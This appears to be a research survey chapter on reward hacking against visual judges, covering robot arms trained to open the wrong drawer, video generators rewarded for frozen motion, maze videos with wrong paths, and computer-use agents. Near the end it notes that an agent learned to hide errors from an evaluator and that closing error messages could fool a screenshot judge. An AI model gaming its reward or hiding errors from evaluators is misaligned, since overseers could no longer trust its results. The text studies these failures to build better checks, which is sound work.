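The results for general-purpose models will also date quickly. OpenAI and Google have released newer models than the ones in these experiments, and those may hallucinate success less often. This needs testing, because newer models were not always better judges on the RoboReward recordings.

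### Caution and the supply of reward

A judge that withholds reward in doubtful cases is harder to fool, but it may give a policy too little reward to learn from. SOLE-R1 tends to score low when it is unclear whether the robot has grasped an object or pushed a part fully into place. Schroeder and colleagues note that this reduces hacking but also denies the robot the credit for near misses that it needs to learn.

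A cautious judge can reject so many successes that a policy rarely earns a reward. For the square nut, the judge accepted only 6.7% of the finished clips with the new instruction. If it accepted a policy's own successes at the same rate, and the policy succeeded in one attempt out of ten, the policy would earn a reward about once in 150 attempts. Schroeder and colleagues' real robot made about 75 attempts an hour, so the first reward would take about two hours. They ended their real-robot experiments with SOLE-R1 after two hours.

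Rewarding partial progress lets the policy start learning sooner, but makes it easier to earn reward for an unfinished task. SOLE-R1's reward at each time step is the current level of progress, not the change since the previous step, so a policy can earn reward by hovering near a handle, as in the earlier example with the cup. Schroeder and colleagues also tried a reward based on changes in progress, but concluded that the simpler version was good enough.

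Some changes to a judge reduce both problems. The full version of SOLE-R1 was harder to exploit than the version without general spatial training, and its policies succeeded more often. In the stick task, rewriting the instruction raised the share of successes the judge recognised from zero to 41% and added no false positives on the clips.

A strict judge is also more practical with a better starting policy, because a robot that already succeeds 20% of the time can still earn a fair number of rewards. A much weaker policy still earns too few. Schroeder and colleagues tried to steer a trained robot policy towards a specific goal in a cluttered scene, where it succeeded only 2% of the time. Rewarding it only for success failed entirely. Rewarding it with SOLE-R1's imperfect estimates of progress raised the success rate to a median of 12%.

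## When success and the wrong behaviour rise together

Teams usually trust a visual judge if it separates successes from failures on recordings and if the true success rate rises when a policy trains on the judge's scores. *CriticHack* (Luo et al., preprint, October 2026) describes judges that passed both checks while the robot policies trained on their scores learned to act on the wrong object.

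### Opening the wrong drawer

In the drawer task, a simulated robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm and doesn't open the middle one far enough, the attempt is a wrong-object failure. In most of the other failures, the robot makes little or no progress.

The robot's controller is a diffusion policy, in which a neural network called the denoiser turns random numbers, over several steps, into a short sequence of movements that suits the current camera images. Luo and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate successful demonstrations, after which it succeeded in 17.2% of executions and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. They then retrained all 252 million parameters of the denoiser by reinforcement learning, in 40 rounds of 126 executions.

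The main judge was Robometer. A separate camera filmed each execution, and Robometer received eight evenly spaced frames with the instruction "open the middle drawer". The reward was its estimated probability of success at the last frame. Control runs used the same starting policy, training method and number of executions, but their reward was how far the middle drawer had actually opened in the simulator, divided by 54 mm and capped at 1.

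Each trained policy then attempted the task 512 times, with the same random seeds as the starting policy. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
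| True drawer opening | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |

With Robometer, the policy ended up opening the right drawer in about 27% of executions and the wrong one in about 25%. The true reward produced at least as much success with almost no increase in wrong-object failures, so success on this task can rise without those failures rising too.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second machine with three more runs for each of these two rewards. Across all sixteen runs, wrong-object failures increased by at least 7.4 points in every run with Robometer and by no more than 4.1 points in any run with the true reward. If the choice of reward made no difference, the two groups would separate this completely about twice in 10,000 comparisons.

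Across the eight Robometer runs, about half of the extra successes were executions in which the robot opened the middle drawer but also pulled out the upper one. Successes in which it didn't pull out the upper drawer rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points in the control runs.

Over the eight Robometer runs, successes and wrong-object failures each rose by about 10 points, and both gains came from a 20.1-point fall in other failures. The KL rule predicts both gains because each outcome scored about twice the average of .32 for all executions.

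A second starting policy, the "warm start", used a different drawer layout and had already trained on scores from RoboReward and Robometer. Further training with Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points from 23.0%, and its rate of wrong-object failures by 3.8 points from 16.6%. Luo and colleagues matched 2,560 executions with the starting policy's executions on the same seeds. Of the starting policy's other failures, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training had mostly replaced fumbled attempts with opening a drawer, whether or not it was the right one.

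Liang and colleagues used the published recipe in the table to train a real robot arm with Robometer. The recipe penalizes the policy for every time step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the probability of success passes .6. Luo and colleagues checked this stopping rule on 4,464 drawer executions from a separate experiment. It declared success in 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of true successes. In executions of 300 steps, it also stopped the wrong-object failures about 60 steps earlier on average than the true successes, so the policy received a smaller time penalty for opening the wrong drawer.

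The policies trained with Robometer had moved about as far from the starting policy as those trained with the true reward, so a larger change in behaviour doesn't explain the difference. The 20 mm limit doesn't explain it either, because the gap between the two rewards remained at every limit Luo and colleagues tried, from 5 to 50 mm.

### The same policies on a real arm

Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three trained policies per reward on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, without any further training. Each group made 120 attempts. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of them, the policies trained with Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained with the true reward in 10.0%. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. They had chosen this comparison before the first attempt.

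Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true reward. These gains are less certain because both intervals include zero or come very close to it. A team that saw only these attempts and didn't count wrong drawers would probably have concluded that Robometer worked about as well as the true reward.

All the training was in simulation, so the experiment shows that the habit carries over to a real robot but doesn't show whether training on real video would produce it. Robometer's scores on real videos of the starting policy suggest that it could, since wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .34 for successes and .10 for all attempts. However, these videos included only 10 wrong-object failures and 13 successes.

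### Why the judge looked accurate

Robometer's overall AUROC looked good because most failures were easy to recognise, as in the small example earlier. Call the successes S, the wrong-object failures W and the other failures N. Then

AUROC(S against all failures) = λ × AUROC(S against W) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(S against N),

where λ is the number of wrong-object failures divided by the number of all failures. The starting policy produced 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so λ = 72/424, or about .17. Robometer's AUROC was .539 against the wrong-object failures and .914 against the others:

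.17 × .539 + .83 × .914 = .850.

The respectable total comes almost entirely from the second term. If Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the first term would be zero and the total would still be .76. If it had scored every such failure below every success, the total would be .93. Someone comparing two judges by overall AUROC could easily choose the one that misjudges every wrong-drawer failure, because it is slightly better at recognising a robot that hasn't moved anything.

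The total AUROC also depends on which failures the policy produces, so a judge can become less accurate during training even if the judge itself doesn't change. After training with Robometer, wrong-object failures made up about 34% of all failures. This change in the mix of failures would have lowered the total to .78 even if both of Robometer's component AUROCs had stayed the same.

Watching the highest-scored executions would have been more informative in the warm-start experiments. Luo and colleagues ranked nearly 21,000 executions from the starting policy and from policies at several stages of training. Of the 16 that Robometer scored highest, 13 were wrong-object failures, although the overall AUROC on the same executions was .813.

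To find out what Robometer was missing, Luo and colleagues kept the recorded frames and changed only the instruction. When the instruction named the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to executions that opened the middle one. Their mean score rose from .68 to .75, while the mean for executions that opened the top drawer fell from .62 to .60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", all scores dropped below .02. Robometer evidently responds to the kind of task in the instruction, but not to which drawer it names. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake. When the instruction named the top drawer, it gave a mean grade of 4.91 to executions that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one.

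This rules out correcting the judge by scoring each execution under both instructions and subtracting one score from the other. Naming the top drawer raises the score of executions that opened the middle one, so the subtraction penalises the successful executions. The resulting AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures was .19, far worse than guessing.

The mismatched instructions in Robometer's training didn't prevent this mistake, perhaps because a judge can reject many of them by looking only at the action. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) creates similar examples by editing images to put a different object in front of the gripper and move the requested object elsewhere, leaving the robot's pose unchanged. The substitute looks different from the requested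 object, though, unlike a second drawer in the same cabinet.

### Wrong objects in other tests

The error also occurs with objects other than look-alike drawers. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that was supposed to put an onion in a big pot but left it on the table and put an egg on the pot instead. The correct grade was 1 out of 5, but the two RoboReward models gave 4 and 5. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading robot reward models systematically over-rewarded shortcuts that only superficially complete a task. They blame the shortage of recorded failures, which are expensive to collect and missing from many published datasets.

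The broadest test is in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which ran 27 judges on 1,117 videos of real robots and labelled when each robot gained or lost progress. General-purpose models were much more likely to lower their estimate after the robot dropped something than at other times, but hardly more likely to after it put an object in the wrong place. Specialised judges detected wrong placements more often, with Robometer among the best, but each missed at least half of the resulting losses of progress. A wrong placement, unlike a drop, looks like progress to a judge that doesn't compare the destination with the instruction.

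Robometer's final scores did better in the same study. Few of the failures involving a wrong object or destination, or a movement without the required effect, scored as high as a typical completed attempt at the same task. This helps anyone using the judge to pick the best recordings, but in training, a wrong-object failure can become more common even if it scores lower than a success.

### Predicting what training would do

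Shapira and colleagues had tested the direction of the rule's predictions without retraining, by having language models generate several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Luo and colleagues used a second simulated task to test whether the rule could predict the result of full reinforcement learning in advance.

The robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a second cube nearby that is either almost the same red or clearly blue. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the second cube. It mostly chose a cube by position, so when Luo and colleagues swapped the cubes, it usually still reached for the same place and stacked the other cube.

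A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct stack here, not a failed attempt as in the drawer task. The relevant question is which of the two scores higher. For the red and near-red cubes, Robometer's mean scores were as follows:

| Cube the robot stacked | Taken from the first position | Taken from the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Bright red (correct) | .55 | .73 |
| Near-red (wrong) | .52 | .67 |

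Robometer scored the correct cube a little higher in either position, but the position affected the score more than the cube did. This led to different predictions, all made before training, for three arrangements.

With the red cube first and the near-red cube second, the judge gave a correct stack .55 and a wrong one .67. As the rule predicted, wrong stacks increased, from 20% to 69% of executions. Training the policy on true success instead of the judge's score eliminated them.

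With the positions of the two cubes swapped, Robometer scored a correct stack .73 and a wrong one .52. The rule predicted no increase in wrong stacks, and they fell from 18% to zero. Robometer and the instruction were unchanged, so whether the judge was safe to train on depended on the cubes' positions.

In the third arrangement, the red cube was back in the first position, and the second position held the near-red cube in half of the executions and the blue cube in the other half. Robometer gave stacks of the blue cube very low scores. Applied to each colour separately, the rule would predict more wrong stacks whenever the near-red cube was present. But the policy chose one position for both colours, and the first position scored higher on average across them. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong stacks would not increase with either colour, and wrong stacks disappeared with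 both.

In the last two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. The third prediction is the most convincing because the simpler version of the rule would have predicted the wrong result. It also shows that applying the rule requires some knowledge of how the policy makes its choices.

### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that requires only the starting policy:

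1. Run the starting policy once on the test set.
2. Label each execution as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every execution with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the executions they compete with.

The last step makes the comparison with all executions in the drawer task and with correct stacks in the stacking task. The check used between 120 and 512 executions, while a single training run used 5,040. On a real robot without a simulator to supply the labels, a person could label the executions by watching a few hundred videos, which is tedious but feasible.

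The table shows all nine cases in which the whole denoiser was retrained after the check. "Restored" refers to a modified reward, explained below, in which the other objects are returned to their original positions before Robometer scores the images.

| Task, starting point and reward | Mean score, wrong object | Mean score, comparison | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
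| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, warm start, Robometer | .70 | .34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Drawer, restored | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, red first, near-red second | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red first, red second | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
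| Stacking, red first, near-red or blue second | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, red first, near-red second, restored | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The asterisks mark the two predictions that Luo and colleagues made after training. They made the other seven in advance, and all nine were correct. (The .45 is a calculation from Robometer's scores for near-red and blue stacks. The rise from 14% to 16% was no larger than the rise with the true reward.)

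Nine out of nine is a strong result, but the cases are far from independent. They cover two tasks, four share the same drawer policy and layout, and all but one use some version of Robometer's scores. The choice of comparison also matters a great deal. In the two stacking arrangements where wrong stacks disappeared with ordinary Robometer, the mean scores for all executions were .34 and .30, both lower than the wrong-object means in the table. Someone using the drawer version of the check would therefore have erred on the side of caution, rejecting the judge in two cases where it worked well.

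Luo and colleagues got a much larger set of results from a simpler kind of training, in which they left the denoiser unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. With this training, the rule gives the best choice exactly for the drawer task and approximately for stacking. Over 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of .89.

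Some of these runs pushed the policy much harder towards high scores. In one drawer run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 executions, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Anyone who measured true success would notice the drop. The milder training of the full policy was harder to diagnose because it could still turn many fumbled attempts into successes, so success could rise along with the wrong behaviour.

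In the five drawer runs of this kind with Robometer, the gap between the mean score for wrong-object failures and the overall mean score correlated at .80 with the later increase in those failures. The AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at only .10 with that increase. Five runs are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the results fit the argument that how a judge ranks successes against look-alikes does not determine whether the look-alikes spread.

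The rule is worse at predicting the size of a change when training alters the whole policy. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's executions until their mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. For the first drawer policy with Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, while the measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For another reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but the measured rise was 16 points. Reweighting can't predict the new behaviour that the retrained policies learned.

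The second step of the check has a more serious limitation, because someone has to decide in advance which failures to label. At one stage, the warm-start policy trained on copies of an execution that an earlier study had optimised against a learned reward. In that execution, the robot pushed the upper drawer shut and never opened the middle one. The drawer task's definitions would count this as an "other failure", along with attempts in which the robot never touched the cabinet. If a judge scored it highly, the category's low average could hide that score, just as the overall AUROC hid the wrong-drawer failures.

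### Putting the other objects back

Gentler training is not enough when the check rejects a judge, so Luo and colleagues changed what the judge sees. In simulation, they store the complete state of the scene at each of the eight frames. After an execution ends, they return every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, leave the robot and the named object as they were, and render the frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction.

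If the robot opens the upper drawer, the new images show its hand near a drawer that has not moved. The mean score for wrong-object failures fell from .61 to .19, while the mean for successes fell only from .64 to .61. Robometer hadn't changed and still didn't distinguish between the drawers named in the instruction, but only the correct drawer could appear to open in the new images.

Across three drawer policies trained on this reward, success rose by 14.1 points (interval ± 4.1) and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points (interval ± 3.7), almost the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69% wrong stacks, the new reward eliminated them and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies trained this way succeeded about as often as those trained with ordinary Robometer scores, but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts,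 less than half the other policies' rate.

A control experiment confirmed that moving the objects back made the difference. Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again but left every object where it had ended up. In the stacking task, the three policies trained on these images produced between 47 and 91 wrong stacks in 128 executions. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in 26% of executions, about as often as with the original frames.

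A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. It failed badly on the drawer task because the robot usually nudges another drawer while opening the right one. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 broke the rule. After training with this rule, the policy succeeded in only 25 of 512 executions. Restoring the objects works better because such nudges then don't affect the reward.

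The method ignores real damage in the same way. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer would earn full reward, since the glass is upright again in the new images. The method would also cause problems in tasks where the robot must move something the instruction doesn't mention. If the instruction is to fetch a cup from a closed cupboard, restoring the cupboard door would make the cup appear to have passed through a closed door. This problem doesn't arise in the drawer or stacking tasks.

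The repair needs no success labels, but it needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can restore a stored scene. The policies on the real arm were trained in simulation, so the experiment doesn't show how to repair a reward for training on real video.

Labels can replace the simulator if there are enough of them. For the warm-start policy, Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 384 executions with known outcomes, using features from the policy's own cameras. Using the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points and slightly reduced wrong-object failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score didn't improve the results further. The classifier works only for this task, and its training examples included executions by policies that had already trained against a learned judge, so it had seen some of the failures that such training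 produces.

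## Generated video and screenshots judged by appearance

Researchers can also train an image or video generator as a policy. The generator produces a picture or clip from a prompt, and a visual judge scores it. Each finished sample is an execution with a single action, and its score is the reward.

Inside the generator there are many steps. Most current generators start from random noise and remove a little of it at a time until a picture appears. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, treat each of these steps as an action. The state is the half-finished sample together with the prompt and the step number, and the reward arrives only at the end. The method in their title, group relative policy optimization, generates several samples for the same prompt and compares each sample's reward r with the others:

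A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four samples receive rewards of .2, .4, .4 and .6, A is about 1.4 for the best, −1.4 for the worst and 0 for the other two. Training makes the steps that led to the best sample more likely and those that led to the worst less likely. Many generators always turn the same initial noise into the same picture, so the method adds fresh noise during generation so that training has different steps to compare.

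If the judge is a neural network, developers can train the generator more directly by calculating how each pixel would have to change to raise the score and adjusting the generator accordingly. This is even closer to an attack on an image classifier, because training uses the judge's sensitivity to individual pixels.

A generated picture is itself the thing being judged, unlike a photograph of a drawer, which is only evidence about the drawer. If the prompt asks for six turtles, the true outcome is the number of turtles in the picture. A judge that received the whole sample and read it correctly could not be wrong about that number.

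Visual judges can misread generated images, and generators can learn to exploit these errors. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black and others (2023) used a vision-language model's answers to train an image generator. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to draw text naming the number instead of that many animals. Image generators sometimes draw text even without this training, so the training could reinforce that behavior.

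### Why single frames don't reward motion

A judge that scores each frame separately can't detect the order of the frames or the movement between them. If the reward is the average of the frame scores, a still video made by repeating a clip's highest-scoring frame always scores at least as high as the clip itself. A clip whose four frames score .6, .9, .7 and .8 averages .75, while four copies of its second frame average .9. Prompting for movement doesn't necessarily help, since a single frame of a dog in mid-stride already matches "a dog running".

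Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Forcing*, ran into this problem when they trained a generator that produces video in successive chunks. After learning from 1,400 samples of a slower generator's output, it made videos with consistent motion but little texture. The team then trained it on scores from ImageReward, a model that rates how well a single image fits a prompt, and scored only the last frame of each video. When they scored randomly chosen frames instead, the measured degree of motion fell by more than 10 percentage points.

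The researchers believe that ImageReward encouraged attractive still images because it doesn't measure continuity between frames. Scoring only the last frame doesn't reward motion either, but it constrains the rest of the video less. This version's total score on VBench, a standard set of video tests, rose from 68.77 before the reward training to 84.92, so a frame-level judge can be very useful if one limits what it scores.

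The evidence for the cause is weak. The paper gives the loss of motion as a single figure without a table, and Zhang and colleagues also saw motion decline when they trained one generator to imitate another. Video can therefore become more static for reasons unrelated to the judge.

### Edited videos that stop moving

The obvious remedy is to reward something that depends on several frames. But *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for refining trained generators, notes that reliable labels for motion and timing are scarce and expensive. A common substitute is temporal consistency, which measures how similar neighbouring frames are and so penalises movement as well as flicker.

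*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao et al., 2026) measured the consequences for generators that edit an existing video. If the instruction is to change a walking person's clothes, the person should keep walking. The reward it examined combined how well the frames match the instruction, how much of the original video they preserve, and their temporal consistency.

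The team took 120 edited videos from eight generators and made three altered copies of each, all as long as the original. The first copy showed every second frame twice, the second showed every fourth frame four times, and the third repeated the opening frame throughout. Measured consistency rose from 0.869 for the original edits to 0.919, 0.950 and 1.000 for the copies, in that order.

The combined reward gave its highest score to one of the altered copies in 97% of cases. Without the consistency term, this fell to 62%. Random choice would pick an altered copy 75% of the time, since three of the four candidates were altered. The other two terms therefore didn't favour stillness, but their scores barely changed from copy to copy, so they did nothing to offset the consistency term's bias toward it.

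The same baseline matters for judges that watch the whole video. Li and colleagues count two learned video judges, VideoScore and VideoReward, as biased because they chose an altered copy in 80% and 76% of cases, but these rates are close to chance. However, the part of VideoReward that rates motion quality chose an altered copy 98% of the time and gave its highest average score to the frozen clips.

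Claude Opus 4.8, a general-purpose model, easily recognised frozen clips. It rated them 3.71 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.29 for the original edits. But it missed the milder loss of motion in copies with doubled or quadrupled frames, which it rated 5.38 and 5.29 respectively.

Twenty-five people compared 100 pairs of videos, with five votes per pair, and chose the video that better followed the instruction. They preferred the original edit to the copy with doubled frames in 96% of votes and to the copy with quadrupled frames in 98%. They also rejected every video in which the team had replaced the motion with smooth motion from a different source. Across these three kinds of pair, the combined reward matched the majority vote only 32% of the time, and VideoReward's motion rating matched it 23% of the time.

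### What optimisation did to the motion

The altered copies show that the reward is higher for videos with less motion, but a generator might never produce videos like these copies by itself. Li and colleagues therefore optimised against the reward in two ways.

They first left the generator unchanged and adjusted the starting noise for a single video. After improving its appearance, they held the appearance scores at that level, so only the consistency term could raise the reward further. The reward and the agreement with the text rose steadily, the latter from 0.61 to 0.72, while the motion measure fell 55%, from 0.044 to 0.020.

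They then trained the generator itself using the gradient of the reward with respect to the pixels. Motion fell by 28% on average, and by 61% among videos that had real motion to begin with. Agreement with the text improved here too. The 61% figure appears to rest on only six videos. According to the paper, the team's own reward preserved motion better than the combined reward on every video in this group, with a p-value of .016 on a one-sided sign test, which is the value six wins out of six would give (1/64).

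The result also depends on the generator. With a second generator, CogVideoX-2b, the same combined reward increased motion by 19% over eight videos. On that generator, using VideoScore as the reward reduced motion by 42%, and using a measure based on optical flow, the estimated movement of pixels between frames, reduced it by 88%. Training against a judge that favors still videos can therefore reduce motion, but it does not always do so.

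Generating several ordinary videos and keeping the one with the highest combined reward caused no comparable loss. The reward was still higher for videos with less motion, but none of the candidates resembled the altered copies, so there was little stillness to select for.

### A judge that receives the motion

Li and colleagues built their own reward from a 32-billion-parameter vision-language model that they had already trained on human ratings of edited videos. They first checked whether the model's internal representation contained enough information about motion. A simple classifier using this representation told frozen clips from original edits with 96.2% accuracy, but its accuracy on the milder copies was only 52.9%, about the same as guessing.

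They therefore gave the model the differences between neighbouring frames as an additional input:

Δ_t = tanh(x_{t+1} − x_t),

where x_t contains the pixel values of frame t. The function tanh keeps small differences almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. When two frames are identical, Δ_t is zero.

The team then trained the model on pairs of videos to score original edits above copies with less motion. This alone might have taught it to reward any movement, so they added copies in which every frame was randomly shifted and rotated a little, and trained the model to score these lower too. Another term kept its scores close to those of the earlier version so that it would still judge quality. The table shows the effect of removing each part in turn. In the first two columns, 50% is chance.

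| Version of the reward | Prefers original to doubled frames | Prefers original to jittered frames | Correlation with human quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 100% | .57 |
| Without frame differences | 47% | 67% | .56 |
| Without jittered examples | 100% | 53% | .49 |
| Without the tie to earlier scores | 87% | 100% | .40 |

Doubling frames makes the slowed copies easy to recognise, because every other frame is identical to the one before it. A generator that gradually slows its videos would not produce these repeats, so the team also tested the model on clips slowed to a fifth of their speed by blending neighbouring frames, a method not used in its training. It still preferred the original in 95% of cases.

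Training the two generators on the new reward increased motion by 1% and 9%. This result matters most for the reward's intended use, though it comes from the same small sets of videos. The reward's clearest remaining weakness is smooth motion taken from another video. The raters always rejected such motion, but the reward matched their judgment on only 77% of those pairs. With longer training, a generator might learn to exploit this weakness.

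Ordinary tests can miss a reward's preference for videos with the motion removed. The combined reward preferred an altered copy 97% of the time, but its correlation with human quality ratings of the original edits was .55, almost the same as the new reward's .57. The correlations were so close because none of the rated videos had been altered to remove motion.

### Confident movement along the wrong path

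A judge that receives the whole video can still misread it. In *Wan-R1*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to solve mazes. Given a picture of a maze, it has to produce a video in which an object, such as a coloured ball, travels from the start to the goal. After the generator had learned from videos of correct solutions, they trained it further with several rewards. For one of these, they asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, whether the video solved the maze.

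The table shows the results for regular grid mazes. The last column gives the average share of the correct path that the object completed before its first mistake.

| Training | Followed the best path exactly | Reached the goal | Path completed before first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution videos only | 33.3% | 76.4% | 60.6% |
| Then the vision-language judge | 11.1% | 55.6% | 42.4% |
| Then exact path matches only | 58.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
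| Then the combined path reward | 61.1% | 75.0% | 78.6% |

Training on the judge's scores made the generator worse at mazes. According to Liu and colleagues, the generator learned to show the object moving along plausible but wrong paths. The judge gave these videos high scores because the object was clearly visible and moved smoothly, apparently towards a goal. The walls and the path were also visible, but the judge would have had to compare them to see that the path was wrong.

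The paper doesn't report how the judge's average score changed during training, so the evidence for reward hacking is the team's description and the drop in correct solutions. The one example it prints shows a different error, in which the judge misread the video. The video has visible glitches, but the judge wrote that there were none and gave it a perfect score of 1.0. The robot judges made a similar error when they described grasps that never happened. Qwen2.5-VL is a small, older model, and a current one may check paths better.

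The reward that worked didn't ask for an opinion. A tracking program follows the object through the generated frames and records its path. The reward then compares this path with the best solution, which is known because a program generated the maze:

R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision + 0.2 × fidelity.

Exact match is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. Precision is the share of the path completed before the first mistake. Fidelity is the average share of background pixels that stay close to their values in the first frame.

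Suppose the best path has ten steps and the maze stays intact. A video that goes wrong at the seventh step earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. An equally smooth video that goes wrong at the first step earns only 0.2, and a correct solution earns 1. In the table Liu and colleagues present, rewarding only exact matches did almost as well as giving this partial credit, so most of the improvement over the vision-language judge came from checking the path. They nevertheless argue that partial credit is essential because exact matches are too rare to learn from.

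The fidelity term is there because a video generator also draws the maze. Without this term, the generator could score well by changing the maze in later frames, for example by removing a wall, which a robot usually can't do. A judge that checked only whether the object touched a wall in each frame would miss the change.

With a weight of 0.2, however, the fidelity term is a weak deterrent. If a missing wall covered 2% of the background in every later frame, the reward would fall by only 0.004. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, fidelity fell from 94.1% to 73.0% during this training, while exact solutions rose from 4.2% to 30.6%. At the weights above, the lost fidelity lowered the reward by about 0.04 on average, and the additional exact solutions raised it by about 0.08. Liu and colleagues note that the drop in fidelity needs further investigation. It doesn't prove that the generator cheated,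 but the generator could have increased its reward by sacrificing fidelity for exact solutions.

Path matching also requires a known answer. For videos of a robot walking to a named target, the team had no list of correct steps, so they compared each generated video with a recording of a real robot on the same route. The reward combined the similarity of corresponding frames, the timing of changes, and the match between the first and last frames. After training, the routes implied by the generator's videos had roughly half the position error they had before. This reward still depends on appearance, but a video scores well only if it resembles one correct recording, which is much harder with a wrong route.

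### Equally accurate judges, different videos

Most requests for video have no single correct answer, so developers still need learned judges. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that two such judges with almost the same accuracy can train a generator differently.

People labelled each video as pass or fail, according to whether bodies kept a plausible shape and objects obeyed physical laws. The usual way to train a reward model on these labels is to pair a passing video with a failing one and push the passing video's score higher, using the formula Christiano and colleagues used for people's choices between clips. This training doesn't limit how far one passing video can score above another. If some passing videos share an irrelevant feature, the reward model may score them much higher than other passing videos, and the generator will then learn to produce that feature.

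Lian and colleagues added pairs of two passing videos, with a target probability of 50% that either one is better. If the scores differ by d, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)), the training loss for such a pair is

−½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

This is lowest (0.69) when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2, so the extra pairs pull the scores of passing videos together.

Group training divides scores by their standard deviation, which removes their overall scale but not the shape of their distribution. In a group of eight videos, as in this study, if seven score the same and one scores higher, the higher one gets A = 2.6, however small the gap. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the best video gets only A = 1.5. A judge that gives isolated high scores therefore concentrates training on a few videos.

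The table shows the judges' accuracy and two automatic ratings of the videos after training. Human fidelity rates people's anatomy, clothes and identity.

| Pairs used to train the judge | Judge's accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | – | .843 | −.098 |
| Pass and fail | 77.6% | .869 | .172 |
| Pass and fail, two passes, two fails | 77.8% | .870 | .069 |
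| Pass and fail, two passes | 78.3% | .900 | .330 |

Treating two failures as equal didn't help, probably because one failed video can be much worse than another. Pairing passes with passes produced the best ratings, although it raised the judge's accuracy by less than a point.

The ratings may not be reliable, however. The motion-quality rating comes from the same 2025 research as the one that scored altered copies higher in 98% of the editing tests, so a higher value doesn't prove that the videos move better. About four fifths of the gain in human fidelity between the second and last rows comes from the identity component, which measures whether a person keeps looking like the same person. A person who hardly moves would also score well on that component. The paper doesn't directly measure the amount of motion, so some of the improvement could have come from stiller videos.

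In these experiments, the judge stayed fixed while the generator trained. Other teams keep retraining it on the generator's newest videos.

### What the last screenshot leaves out

A computer-use agent is a policy that operates a computer with mouse clicks and key presses. The simplest visual judge for it receives the task and a screenshot of the final screen.

A screenshot shows only part of the computer's state, so a success and a failure can produce the same image. A document with the right text can look the same whether or not the agent has saved it. A settings page may show a switch in its new position before the change has reached the server. An email may show the right name but have the wrong address.

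The last screen also doesn't show what the agent did along the way. An agent that bought two tickets by mistake may finish on the same kind of confirmation page as an agent that bought one. An agent that deleted a folder to make room for a download finishes with the download on the screen. Screenshots from every step would reveal most of these errors if the judge compared them, but they wouldn't reveal whether a document had been saved if no screen showed it.

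The agent also has more control over the picture than most robots do. It determines which window is in front at the end and how far the page has scrolled, and it can close error messages. In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, an agent learned to hide errors from an evaluator who read its log. Closing an error message before the last screenshot would similarly hide the error from a visual judge.

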